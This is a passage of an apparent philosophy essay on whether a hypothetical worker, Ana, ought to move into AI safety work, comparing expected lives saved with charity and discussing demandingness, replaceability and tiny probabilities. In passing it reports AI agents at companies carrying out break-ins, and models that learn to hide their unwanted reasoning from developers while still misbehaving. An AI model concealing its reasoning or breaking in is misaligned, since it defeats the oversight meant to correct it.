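Dividing the field's total effect by the number of people in it gives the average effect per worker, but Ana would be an extra worker. If earlier recruits have already taken the most promising projects, she will add less than the average.

How much less depends on how the field's effect grows with its size. Suppose the effect is proportional to *nᵃ*, where *n* is the number of workers. One more worker then adds *a* times the average. If *a* is one half, the field must quadruple to double its effect, and the next person adds half the average. Returns might diminish faster than that, with each doubling of the field adding only the same fixed amount. These are the results if 10,000 people achieve one percentage point in each case:

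| How the field's effect grows | Cut in risk from one more worker | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1 in 1 million | 8,300 |
| With the square root of its size | 1 in 2 million | 4,150 |
| Equally with each doubling from 100 people | 1 in 4.6 million | 1,800 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Returns can even increase for a while, because a new field may lack something that everyone else in it depends on. For example, one experienced manager might allow five beginners to do useful research.

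The average also hides large differences between people. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted its chief executive and others to call for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). If so, in one day he did far more than a ten-thousandth of the field's work. But companies had spent the previous two months disclosing break-ins by their own agents, so his resignation may have been only the last of several causes. Ana also couldn't do the same, because she doesn't work at Anthropic.

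In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin makes a similar claim about everyone who holds these companies to account, including journalists, advocates and employees who object. He thinks they have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them. This explanation is plausible, but he is arguing for more such work and doesn't measure its effect.

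### Whether someone else would do the job

Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year to take a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of the pay. Presumably Amazon could find another engineer and Pivotal could have found another fellow, so Khoriaty's marginal effect depends on who that other fellow was and what they did instead. If they found a different AI safety job, the field gained an extra person, but if they gave up and went into advertising, it gained only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

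Suppose the runner-up for Ana's job would do it 90% as well as an average worker, and would leave the field if rejected. If Ana is average, taking the job adds a tenth of an average worker's effect, or 830 lives instead of 8,300. If she is 30% better than average, she adds four tenths, or 3,320 lives. If she is 20% worse than average, taking the job does harm, because the runner-up would have done it better. Personal fit matters more when other people want the same job, because a modest difference in ability can then make her effect several times larger or turn it negative.

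Ana would be hardest to replace in work that few other applicants can do. Many capable people apply for junior research posts, while employers struggle to find experienced managers and operations staff. Her training might help with measuring how often AI systems misbehave, because dangerous failures are rare, as house fires are, and a small sample can easily miss them. But she would start with little knowledge of AI, and if the danger is only five years away, two years of retraining would use up much of the time she has to help.

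AI companies use the same idea to justify building dangerous systems. They argue that if they slow down, "someone else will get there anyway", as NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* puts it, so a responsible company should get there first. This could be right, but a rival might take longer, and each extra competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. An engineer who justifies her work on more powerful systems by saying someone else would do it should also ask whether someone else would have done her safety work.

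### Work that makes things worse

The calculation so far assumes that safety work makes people safer, which may not always be true. OpenAI researchers tried training models not to think about doing things their developers didn't want. According to 80,000 Hours, this could teach the models to hide such thoughts while still misbehaving. A developer who used the method in good faith would then lose a way of noticing the problem.

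Safety work might also make it easier to justify building dangerous systems. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argues that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes it acceptable for anybody to do the same. The YouTuber Rob Miles, his opponent in a debate, thought the company was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he would prefer that nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reports both views in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. There is also a serious argument that researchers can't learn to make advanced AI safe without building it. A safety job at Anthropic could lower or raise the risk, depending on who is right.

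Suppose Ana's work is 60% likely to lower the risk by one in a million, which would save 8,300 lives in expectation, and 40% likely to raise it by the same amount. Her expected effect is (0.6 − 0.4) × 8,300, or 1,660 lives saved. At even odds it would be zero. The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, her work would cause 1,660 deaths in expectation, even though it would still be more likely to help than to harm.

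### Ana's estimate beside a gift to charity

Ana could keep her job and give 10% of her income, 6,000 dollars a year, to a proven health charity. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, from September 2025, estimates the average cost of saving a life through four programmes it funded in 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives from 6,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | 3,500 dollars | 1.7 |
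| Medicine to prevent malaria | 4,000 dollars | 1.5 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | 4,500 dollars | 1.3 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | 5,500 dollars | 1.1 |

Over 20 years she would save between 22 and 34 lives, if these costs and her income stayed the same.

The next table applies the adjustments to her safety work, with each row adding one to those above it. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a field that reduces the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

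| Assumption | Field cuts risk by 1 point | Field cuts risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has the average effect | 8,300 lives | 83 lives |
| Her work is 40% likely to do equal harm | 1,660 | 16.6 |
| Diminishing returns halve her effect | 830 | 8.3 |
| The runner-up would do 90% as well | 83 | 0.83 |

If the field can cut the risk by a full percentage point, her work saves more lives than the gift, even after every deduction. If the field's effect is 100 times smaller, so is hers, and the gift does better once she allows for the chance of harm. After all the deductions, the work matches the gift when the field cuts the risk by somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of a percentage point. She can't tell from the evidence whether the field's effect is larger or smaller than that.

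Five of the inputs are guesses: the field's total effect, its future size, the odds of doing harm, the rate of diminishing returns and the quality of the runner-up. The field's present size is a rough count. GiveWell's figures are also estimates, but they draw on many high-quality studies of whether the programmes work, and on monitoring by the charities that run them. Multiplying five guesses makes the answer look more exact than it is. The highest figure in the table is 10,000 times the lowest, and a slightly larger chance of harm would make every figure below the top row negative.

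Ana could do both if a safety job paid enough, but a pay cut of more than 6,000 dollars would cost her at least as much as the gift. Counting future generations could also change the comparison. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives. Even the lowest estimate, 0.83 lives, then becomes about 10,000. To rely on that estimate, she would have to act on a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, combined with a 1% chance that the future is so large.

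### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Many people distrust any argument of that form, and a story called Pascal's mugging shows why. Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom wrote the story as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising his offer and eventually claims magical powers. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the man can deliver, a promise of 100 trillion happy days is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal always follows expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

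Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) shows how hard it is to explain why following expected value seems to go wrong when the probabilities are tiny. Fanaticism here is the view that, however small a probability is, a large enough benefit with that probability is better than a modest benefit for certain. His main argument starts with saving one life for certain and proceeds in small steps. A 99.9% chance of saving a million lives seems better. Reducing that chance by another thousandth of its value seems worth it if the number of lives again becomes vastly larger. After about 27,600 such steps, the probability is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

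Someone who rejects the conclusion has to either reject a step or deny that a chain of improvements always ends in something better. Rejecting a step means holding that at some point no benefit is large enough to make up for a trivial drop in probability. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on facts they can't affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt.

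In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people who always maximize expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death, so they should treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and Monton lets it vary between people. His own is about one in two quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

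What a cutoff excludes also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of death might consist of 10,000 accidents, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who ignored everything below one in 100,000 could look at the accidents one at a time and ignore the whole risk. Petra Kosonen has shown that people who discount small probabilities can also accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

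Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* raises a problem closer to Ana's. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of hitting it. If all of them fire, they will probably succeed, but if each operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and everyone dies. Kosonen concludes that in cases like this, people who discount small probabilities should consider what the group can achieve.

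This seems right, and it means that most of Ana's calculation avoids the comparison with the mugger. She may have only a one in a million chance of making the difference, but the field has a one in a hundred chance, which hardly anyone would ignore. Her calculation also counts 8.3 billion people who already exist, whereas the mugger can make his promise as large as he needs. The comparison is much fairer when the present generation isn't enough to justify the work and the argument depends on 10¹⁶ future people. Even then, Monton's cutoff wouldn't rule the work out, because a one in a trillion chance is about 2,000 times higher than the cutoff.

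### Votes and seat belts

A common reply to worries about small chances is that people act on them every day. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser who expects AI to kill everyone, told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars, taking a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save ten seconds. He wouldn't do so, he said, if he had a lot more time left. His arithmetic works. Someone with 40 years to live has about 1.26 billion seconds left, so that risk costs 12.6 seconds in expectation if being hit is always fatal, and it is better to wait. With less than about 32 years left, it is better to cross. (He has ignored the possibility of surviving with two broken legs, and his figure for the risk is a guess.)

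Seat belts are a weaker precedent than they seem, because the habit of wearing one protects a driver over thousands of trips. Roughly 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile trip carries a risk of about one in eight million, but making that trip daily for 50 years carries a total risk of about one in 400. Ana's one in a million is already the total for 20 years of work.

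Voting is a closer match, because many people contribute to one result that affects everyone. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a voter in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people 100 dollars better off, a vote for that candidate has an expected benefit of 500 dollars in total. Someone who votes for that reason can't consistently dismiss a one in a million chance of preventing extinction just because it is small.

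Voting takes an hour, whereas changing careers takes years. The probabilities also rest on different evidence. Gelman and his colleagues could use polls and past results, and close elections do happen. Voters usually know which candidate they are trying to help, but Ana can't be sure that her work does more good than harm. Voting is therefore a counterexample to a general rule against acting on small chances, but it gives her no reason to believe that her own chance is one in a million.

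### Effects nobody can foresee

Almost anything a person does changes the distant future. If Ana stops to let a car pass, its driver gets home a moment later and may conceive a different child, whose descendants will do things nobody can predict. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness, needn't worry us much. Ana has no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a tyrant's birth than that driving on will, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

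Estimating the effect of one person's work is harder when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Better safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI seem trustworthy enough for governments to put it in charge of their armies. These reasons aren't symmetrical, and nobody knows how to weigh them, so Ana can't assume that they cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it affects gifts to charity too. Saving children from malaria changes the size of future populations and the growth of economies, and those effects, good or bad, could eventually be much larger than the lives saved.

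Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) suggests that when the evidence is this poor, it may be more reasonable to have a range of probabilities than a single one. On one plausible rule for choosing with such a range, an option is permissible unless some alternative does better at every probability in the range. Suppose Ana thinks her work has somewhere between a 30% and a 70% chance of helping, and otherwise does equal harm. Her expected effect then ranges from 3,320 lives lost to 3,320 lives saved. Working on AI and doing nothing are both permissible, because neither is better throughout the range.

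Mogensen applies the rule to bed nets and to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He argues that once long-run effects count, the rule may not favor the nets, an unwelcome result for people who compare charities by cost per life saved. Cluelessness is therefore a poor reason for Ana to choose malaria work over AI work, unless she also has a reason to ignore the long-run effects of saving children. Some philosophers respond by looking for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict, usually preventing extinction. But Ana can know that extinction would be bad without knowing whether a particular research project makes it less likely. She can still narrow her range by learning how similar projects have turned out, and she should treat a project whose effects nobody can check as more doubtful than her 60% implies.

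### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Ana may prefer the charity for the simpler reason that over 20 years her gifts will almost certainly save some children's lives, while her work on AI safety would almost certainly save nobody. Her yearly gift buys 1,000 nets at 6 dollars each. Most nets save nobody, but in a 2020 example, GiveWell estimated that 1.6 million nets would save about 1,700 lives, or one for every 940 or so. At that rate, if each net's chance of saving a life is independent, her nets have about a two in three chance of saving at least one child in a year.

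In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the desire to make a difference oneself can conflict with benevolence, the wish for the world to go well, whoever is responsible. Suppose a fire will break out tomorrow in one of two towns, each equally likely, and will kill 100 people unless the district's only fire engine is already there. The engine is in the northern town. Ana can drive it to the southern one, and she would certainly save an injured motorist on the way. Moving it leaves the chance of a deadly fire at 50% and saves a life, so a benevolent person would move it. But moving it also has a 50% chance of making Ana the cause of 100 deaths in the north. If she cares mainly about not making things worse herself, she will leave the engine where it is and not save the motorist.

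When many people each prefer to be certain of helping, they can save fewer lives as a group. Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take a 1 in 500 chance of saving 1,000. If all of them choose certainty, they save 10,000 people. If all of them gamble independently, each will probably save no one, but together they will save 20,000 on average and have about a 99% chance of saving more than 10,000.

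The fire engine example gives Ana a good reason to count the harm she might do as part of the expected value, without giving it extra weight. The donor example helps her less, because the 10,000 safety workers are all trying to affect one event rather than making separate gambles. On her assumptions, there is about a 99% chance that their combined work makes no difference to whether humanity survives. She could spend 20 years on it and never find out whether her work made a difference. If her effect is the 83 lives left after all the deductions, choosing the charity for its greater certainty would save about 50 to 60 fewer lives in expectation.

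## Deciding how much morality asks of one person

If Ana could save 83 lives in expectation by changing jobs, it would be good of her to change. Whether it would be wrong for her to stay at the insurer is a separate question. People admire a passer-by who runs into a burning house, but few think the other passers-by had a duty to follow him in.

### Singer's pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. His principle was that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He also believed a stronger version, under which we may refuse only if helping would mean giving up something of comparable moral importance. Under either version, it makes no difference how far away the victim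 is or how many other people could help.

One does not have to be a utilitarian to accept this. Mogensen is not one, but he told 80,000 Hours that Singer's argument convinced him that we have very strong obligations to help people in severe poverty.

An existential catastrophe would be very bad, so the principle applies to it too. Suppose an AI safety group asks Ana to spend a Saturday checking its statistics. She would lose a day off and might slightly improve work that matters, so she ought to help. This case is less clear than the pond case, because her work will almost certainly save nobody. But if she must save one child when she is sure of succeeding, it would be odd if she had no duty at all to take a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000.

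The difficulty comes when the group asks for the following Saturday too. Giving it up is no greater a sacrifice than giving up the last one, so the same argument applies until she has no Saturdays left. The same reasoning applies to money. If Ana could live on 25,000 dollars a year, the stronger principle would require her to give away most of the other 35,000 (ignoring tax). At GiveWell's figure of 5,500 dollars per life for malaria nets, that would save about six children every year.

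The weaker principle lets her stop sooner, because never seeing her friends is presumably a morally significant loss. But missing a single Saturday with them isn't, and the principle doesn't settle whether she should judge the sacrifices one at a time or all together.

### Williams, Wolf and Kagan

The demandingness objection is that a moral theory is wrong if it requires extreme sacrifice from ordinary people. Its usual target is utilitarianism, which requires everyone to do whatever would produce the most good.

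Bernard Williams gave one reason for the objection in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). People build their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or a craft, and utilitarianism requires them to drop any of these whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Williams thought this was an attack on their integrity, since they would no longer be acting from their own convictions. His objection applies more strongly to some parts of Ana's life than to others. If insurance is only a job to her, she could leave it with her integrity intact, but she might lose that integrity if she abandoned her oldest friend.

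Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) describes someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve at tennis. Wolf was glad that neither she nor the people she loved were like that. Her claim is mainly about what kind of person it is good to be, so Ana could agree with it and still wonder whether morality requires more of her than she wants to give.

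In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan replied that a duty still holds when fulfilling it requires a sacrifice. A man who will die without a new kidney may not steal one from a stranger. If even death doesn't release him from that duty, anyone who thinks a lost holiday would release Ana from a duty to help has to explain why. The natural answer is that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. That seems right, but it means the size of the sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, and it leaves open how much Ana has to help.

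### Giving her own life extra weight

Samuel Scheffler proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have impartially. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, turns it into a simple rule. Morality requires an act of Ana only if the act maximises:

V = her own wellbeing + (1/k) × everyone else's wellbeing

Here *k* is a number greater than 1. If *k* is 100, she may count her own wellbeing a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's. She then has no duty to die for 99 strangers, though she may have a duty to die for 101.

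Mogensen argues that no reasonable *k* would spare people from having to make great sacrifices for the far future. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives, so Ana would have a duty to die for a very slightly larger cut unless *k* were above 100 million. On a less cautious estimate by Bostrom, which gives a 1% chance to a future of space settlement and digital minds, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives, and *k* would have to be even higher.

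Someone might reply that a large number isn't absurd in itself, and that we should judge *k* by what it implies, as Mogensen also does. If Ana could certainly save *n* people by taking some risk of dying, the rule lets her refuse whenever the risk is greater than *n*/*k*. A 500-mile drive carries roughly a one in a million risk of death, according to the British figures used in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). With a *k* of 100 million, she could refuse to make that drive to save 99 people. With a *k* of 10²⁰, she could refuse to drive 70 metres to save everyone on Earth.

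Nobody should accept a rule with that result. But Ana needs such a large *k* only if the future is as large as Bostrom supposes and all those possible lives count. If only the living count, cutting the risk by the same millionth of a percentage point saves 83 people, and a *k* of 84 excuses her from dying for it. In Thorstad's simple model, with a 20% risk in every century, she would need a *k* of about 500. Those weights are large, but many people would accept them in someone deciding whether to die for strangers.

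### Whether heavy duties belong to emergencies

Most people accept that they may have to give up a lot in an emergency. A driver who comes across a crash on an empty road should stop, even if it means missing a flight. This duty takes up little of anyone's life because such crashes are rare. Perhaps, then, morality requires large sacrifices in emergencies and much smaller ones the rest of the time.

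Defending utilitarianism against Williams in 2000, Elizabeth Ashford called the present state of the world "a constant emergency situation", because at every moment some people's lives are in danger and well-off people are able to help. She blames utilitarianism's extreme demands on the state of the world, not on the theory. She thinks that if poverty ended, people could care impartially about everyone and keep their integrity.

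Mogensen answers that the far future would make extreme demands even in a world with no emergency. He uses a model of saving that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey (1928). Every generation is the same size, and everyone within a generation is equally rich. Whatever they don't consume earns a return *r* for their descendants, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The share of output that each generation should save is approximately:

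s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

If *r* is 4%, *δ* is 0.1% and *η* is 1, people must save 97.5% of what they produce. They must live on the remaining 2.5% so that their richer descendants can have more, even though nobody in this example is poor or in danger.

The model is very crude, and a more realistic version by James Mirrlees lowers the figure to at most about half of income. Raising *η* to 2 also roughly halves the figure, because extra wealth for rich descendants then counts for less. But a higher *η* makes the duty to help people who are poor now much more demanding. Someone who spends 36,000 dollars a year would have to give up as much as half of it to stop someone who spends 360 dollars from losing 1%.

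So Ashford's explanation can't be complete. But the model is about saving money, and Ana's problem looks much more like an emergency. A 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years would count as an emergency by any ordinary standard, so she can't excuse herself by saying that emergencies are rare. She can still point out that this one, unlike a car crash, may last for decades, and that even armies at war give their soldiers leave.

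### Doing a fair share

Liam Murphy thinks utilitarianism goes wrong by making people do more when others do less. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part from now on. Other people are responsible for their own duties, and Ana doesn't take on those duties when others ignore them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI safe would take 200 billion dollars a year and that a billion people can afford to contribute. Ana's fair share is 200 dollars a year. If only one person in a thousand pays their share, the project gets 200 million dollars. Under utilitarianism, the people who paid should then give much more, but on Murphy's view they have already done their duty.

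The work itself is harder to share out. If the project needs 100,000 full-time researchers, an equal share for each of a billion people is about 12 minutes a year, which would be useless. A sensible division would have most people pay and a few specialists do the research for a salary. Ana could then do her share by giving money, unless her skills are so rare that the project can't do without her.

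Murphy's limit is hard to accept when the stakes are high. Suppose two children are drowning in Singer's pond and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other, Ana, rescues one child and could easily rescue the second. Most people think she should, even though she has already done her share. A shortfall in AI safety could be worse, because a catastrophe would kill the people who did their share along with those who didn't.

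Mogensen also objects that full cooperation could make the demands of the far future heavier. In the savings model, it is worth saving 97.5% only because later generations will save too. If the next generation were going to spend everything, there would be much less reason to leave it a fortune. Similarly, preventing extinction now is worth more if our descendants will be careful than if they will soon destroy themselves. The recklessness of earlier generations doesn't let Ana do less either, since Murphy's principle counts only what people could do from now on.

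This seems right about saving but less convincing about AI. Careful descendants would make the whole task more valuable, but it might still need only limited money and a limited number of researchers. If everyone alive did their part, each person's share could be small.

### Duties that come from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue that a very good outcome can create a duty even if utilitarianism is false. Their argument has two premises:

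1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and the personal costs are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

A side-constraint is a rule against treating people in certain ways, such as torturing them, even for a good purpose. The premises imply that people ought to choose an option close to the best in those decisions. Greaves and MacAskill think this usually means an option close to the best for the far future.

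Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with the example of war. People are normally entitled to buy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger, but in wartime they may have to give these up. Greaves and MacAskill allow for exceptions, perhaps including a parent's right to save her own child whatever else is at stake, and they deny that the argument could justify atrocities. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls the premise "extremely modest". Its author can't see how anyone could be free to let others die when saving them would require no sacrifice.

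The second premise is more doubtful for someone in Ana's position. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, also conclude that morality requires efforts to help the long-term future, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. Almost any sacrifice is small compared with 10¹⁴ lives, but losing half one's salary is still a large loss in an ordinary life. York distinguishes objections that set a fixed limit on sacrifice from those whose limit depends on how good the reasons are. For example, it would be too demanding to make people donate their eyes to anyone who would get more use out of them, because that isn't a good enough reason for such a loss. Preventing extinction is a much better reason, so the second kind of limit would be higher.

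Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a fixed limit, hardly anyone in a rich country is close to it. That is probably true, but it shows only that most people should do more. Greaves and MacAskill are more confident about where people should give and which career they should choose than about how much they should sacrifice in total. Their argument may therefore help Ana decide where to direct her effort, but not how much effort morality requires of her.

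In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes always create duties. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think the staff should free him however many viewers they annoy. Mogensen argues that if enough people are watching, the outcome in which Jones suffers may be better overall. The staff may therefore have a duty to choose the worse outcome, even with a great deal of value at stake. Karri Heikkinen finds a general conflict between the longtermist argument and views on which small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh serious harm to one. He advises longtermists to argue against such views instead of trying to accommodate them.

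The example doesn't excuse Ana, though. Helping Jones would deprive others of only an hour of football, while the people Ana might help could lose their lives. Her work gives each of them only a tiny chance of survival, but Mogensen doesn't think that makes the benefits trivial. Vaccinating a whole population also gives each person only a small chance of avoiding death, but if the vaccine would save millions, it would be absurd for a doctor to cure one dying patient instead.

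### People who may never exist

Mogensen thinks the high-stakes argument is weak mainly because it relies on benefits to people who don't exist yet. If we make the distant future happier, we also change who is born, so none of the people who live then will be better off than they would have been otherwise.

His example, given in simplified form in Rhys Southan's summary of the paper, is a woman called Hiroko. She can have no child, a mildly happy child or a different, gloriously happy child, and she would be equally content with each. She is allowed to have the mildly happy child instead of none, and to have no child instead of the gloriously happy one. It is then hard to explain why she would be wrong to have the mildly happy child when she could have the gloriously happy one. The gloriously happy child would make the world better, but choosing the mildly happy one isn't worse for anyone.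 If Hiroko kept choosing the mildly happy child forever, she would create a much less happy future than she could have, apparently without ever doing wrong.

The far future could still be important. Philosophers distinguish reasons that require us to act from reasons that only justify acting. Saving a stranger at great risk to oneself could justify breaking a promise, even if nobody has a duty to take the risk. The happiness of possible people might work the same way. It could permit Ana to neglect some of her duties to work on AI, without making that work a duty. If she decided not to do the work, she would no longer be justified in neglecting those duties.

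Greaves and MacAskill think objections of this kind have implausible implications. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on people who aren't born yet, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If benefits to them can't create duties, it is hard to explain why governments have a duty to limit climate change for their sake.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, tries to explain such duties without utilitarianism. He argues that future people already have rights as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist, whoever they turn out to be. In his view, if the present generation spends money on trivial comforts that it could have used to limit climate change, it wrongs people who will live in two thousand years, even if someone solves the problem before then and they never suffer.

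Floris thinks future people have rights, but weaker ones than ours. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, and he argues that the source of a value is worth more than what depends on it. Living people therefore come first when the interests are equally serious. If the money for climate policy could instead feed people who are chronically malnourished now, it should go to them. A serious future interest can still outweigh a trivial present one, so improving the distant future can be one of our main priorities, but not the overriding one.

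I see why a living person might have a stronger claim to our help than a future person, but it is harder to believe that a living person has a stronger claim not to be harmed. Someone who hides a bomb timed to explode in 200 years will kill people who are just as real by then as anyone alive now. Floris's account also fits a permanent dictatorship better than extinction. Under a dictatorship the expected people would exist and suffer, whereas after extinction we would have wronged only the people who died.

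### Duties to family

Utilitarianism gives Ana's father no more weight than a stranger, but most people think she owes him more. Suppose he falls ill and needs ten of her 30 free hours each week. She would owe him those hours, not just be morally free to spend them on him, and they would come out of the time she could otherwise spend on strangers.

Her particular duty to her father is a poor reason to spend those hours on AI safety. The work could help protect him, since he too would die if humanity went extinct, but it would barely change his chance of survival, and he would be much better off with her help at home.

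Harry Lloyd has suggested that nearness in time strengthens a duty to save someone, much as a family tie does. Most philosophers reject this idea. If Lloyd is right, Ana could favour her contemporaries over distant generations, but she would still have strong duties to the living strangers whom an AI catastrophe might kill.

Family duties don't excuse everything. Caring for a sick father can justify missing a month of Saturdays at the AI safety group, but not spending a spare $6,000 on a better car.

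### Preventing a catastrophe and helping to cause one

Unlike Ana, an engineer who trains more powerful systems at an AI company may be adding to the danger. Suppose 10,000 such engineers together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each causes 8,300 deaths in expectation, as many as the average safety worker prevented in the earlier example.

Most people think that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. In a famous case that Mogensen discussed with 80,000 Hours, a surgeon could kill a healthy young man and use his organs to save five patients. Killing him seems plainly wrong, even though more people would survive. If the duty not to impose a risk of death is also stricter than the duty to save, the engineer can't excuse herself as Ana can. Ana may say that helping would demand too much of her, but an engineer who says the same about stopping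 her work is claiming a right to endanger other people for a salary.

Kagan used a similar contrast against Scheffler's prerogative. The rule with *k* depends only on how much each person gains or loses. If *k* is high enough to let Ana keep 10,000 dollars that could have saved a stranger, it is also high enough to let her kill a stranger to gain 10,000 dollars. Anyone who uses the rule therefore also needs a separate rule against harming people, and it is this second rule that constrains the engineer.

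*Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013), a blog post, discusses one exception, a case by the philosopher Julian Savulescu in which a disease leaves people unconscious and only one in six recovers. Doctors can find a patient who would recover and use that patient's blood to save five others, but taking the blood kills the donor. Before anyone falls ill, everyone would have reason to prefer a policy of taking the blood, since it raises each person's chance of surviving the disease from one in six to five in six.

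AI developers could similarly argue that the chance of a cure for ageing makes the gamble worthwhile for everyone. But Savulescu's patients all face the same odds and all stand to gain from the policy, unlike the people whose lives the developers would be gambling with.

An engineer might also say that staying in her job makes things safer, because someone more reckless would replace her. Williams described George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons but needs a job, and is offered one at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Utilitarianism implies that he should accept, but Williams thought this ignored what George's own convictions meant to him. So an engineer who thinks her company's work is wrong can reasonably leave, even if her replacement would be worse. If she stays because she honestly believes that she lowers the risk, she isn't knowingly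 endangering anyone. But she has a strong duty to check that belief, since her salary gives her a motive to hold it.

The duty not to contribute also has to leave room for ordinary life. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, but driving isn't always wrong. Ana contributes slightly to AI development if she pays for a chatbot, or if her pension fund owns shares in an AI company. Her payments make very little difference, and if the fund sold its shares, someone else would buy them. She has some reason to avoid these things when it is easy, but she is far less responsible than the people who decide what the company builds.

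### Whether living people are enough

Singer's argument was already difficult to live with before anyone applied it to AI, and Ana faces a heavy demand even if she doesn't believe in 10¹⁶ future lives. Spending 5,500 dollars on malaria nets saves a life on average. She earns about 30 dollars an hour before tax, so she can earn that much in about 183 hours, or less than five weeks of work.

AI could make the demand heavier or leave it much the same. Twenty years of full-time work is about 40,000 hours. If the whole field cuts the risk by one percentage point, Ana's work over that time would save 830 lives after deductions for possible harm and diminishing returns, or one life for every 48 hours. As a volunteer, she wouldn't be taking anyone else's job. If the field's effect is 100 times smaller, each life takes about 4,800 hours, or roughly three years of all her free time. In that case she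 would do more good by giving away some of her pay.

The philosopher David Sobel points out that undemanding moral theories can be harsh on the people who need help. If Ana is allowed to keep all her money, some children may have to die of malaria. Mogensen doubts that this reply works for the far future, because people who never exist bear no burden. But it does work for the 8.3 billion people who could die in an AI catastrophe, since they would have to bear the risk if everyone were allowed to ignore it.

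Scheffler's prerogative is more useful here than it was for the far future, because it limits how much Ana must give. Suppose *k* is 100 and a child's life is worth as much as the rest of Ana's. She then has to keep paying for nets until giving another 5,500 dollars would reduce the value of her remaining life by 1%. The first gift would probably reduce it by far less. Later gifts would take money she needs for rent, friends and her old age, and at some point the next one would reach the 1% limit, so she could stop.

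None of these arguments produces an exact figure. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't be surprised if most philosophers who reject utilitarianism thought that middle-class people in rich countries had a duty to give 10% of their income to the worst off. For Ana that is $6,000 a year, or the pay for four hours of work a week. The 10% figure is a convention, but it is a reasonable minimum for someone with no dependants and a secure job. Ana could give some of it as time if her work on AI is useful enough.

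Changing careers requires more of her than that, and she may refuse if it would mean a large pay cut or work she dislikes. But if someone offers her a safety job she would enjoy, at about her present salary, and she has good reason to think it would reduce the risk, Singer's weaker principle applies and she ought to take it.

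## Saving, studying and having children under the risk

Ana also has her own future to plan, and AI might kill her before she reaches it. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, raised this worry when he announced that he had left the company. He said that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he couldn't help wondering whether humanity would make it to that point (Fortune, 2025).

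Saving is the easiest of these decisions to analyse, because Ana can save a little more or a little less.

### How much to save

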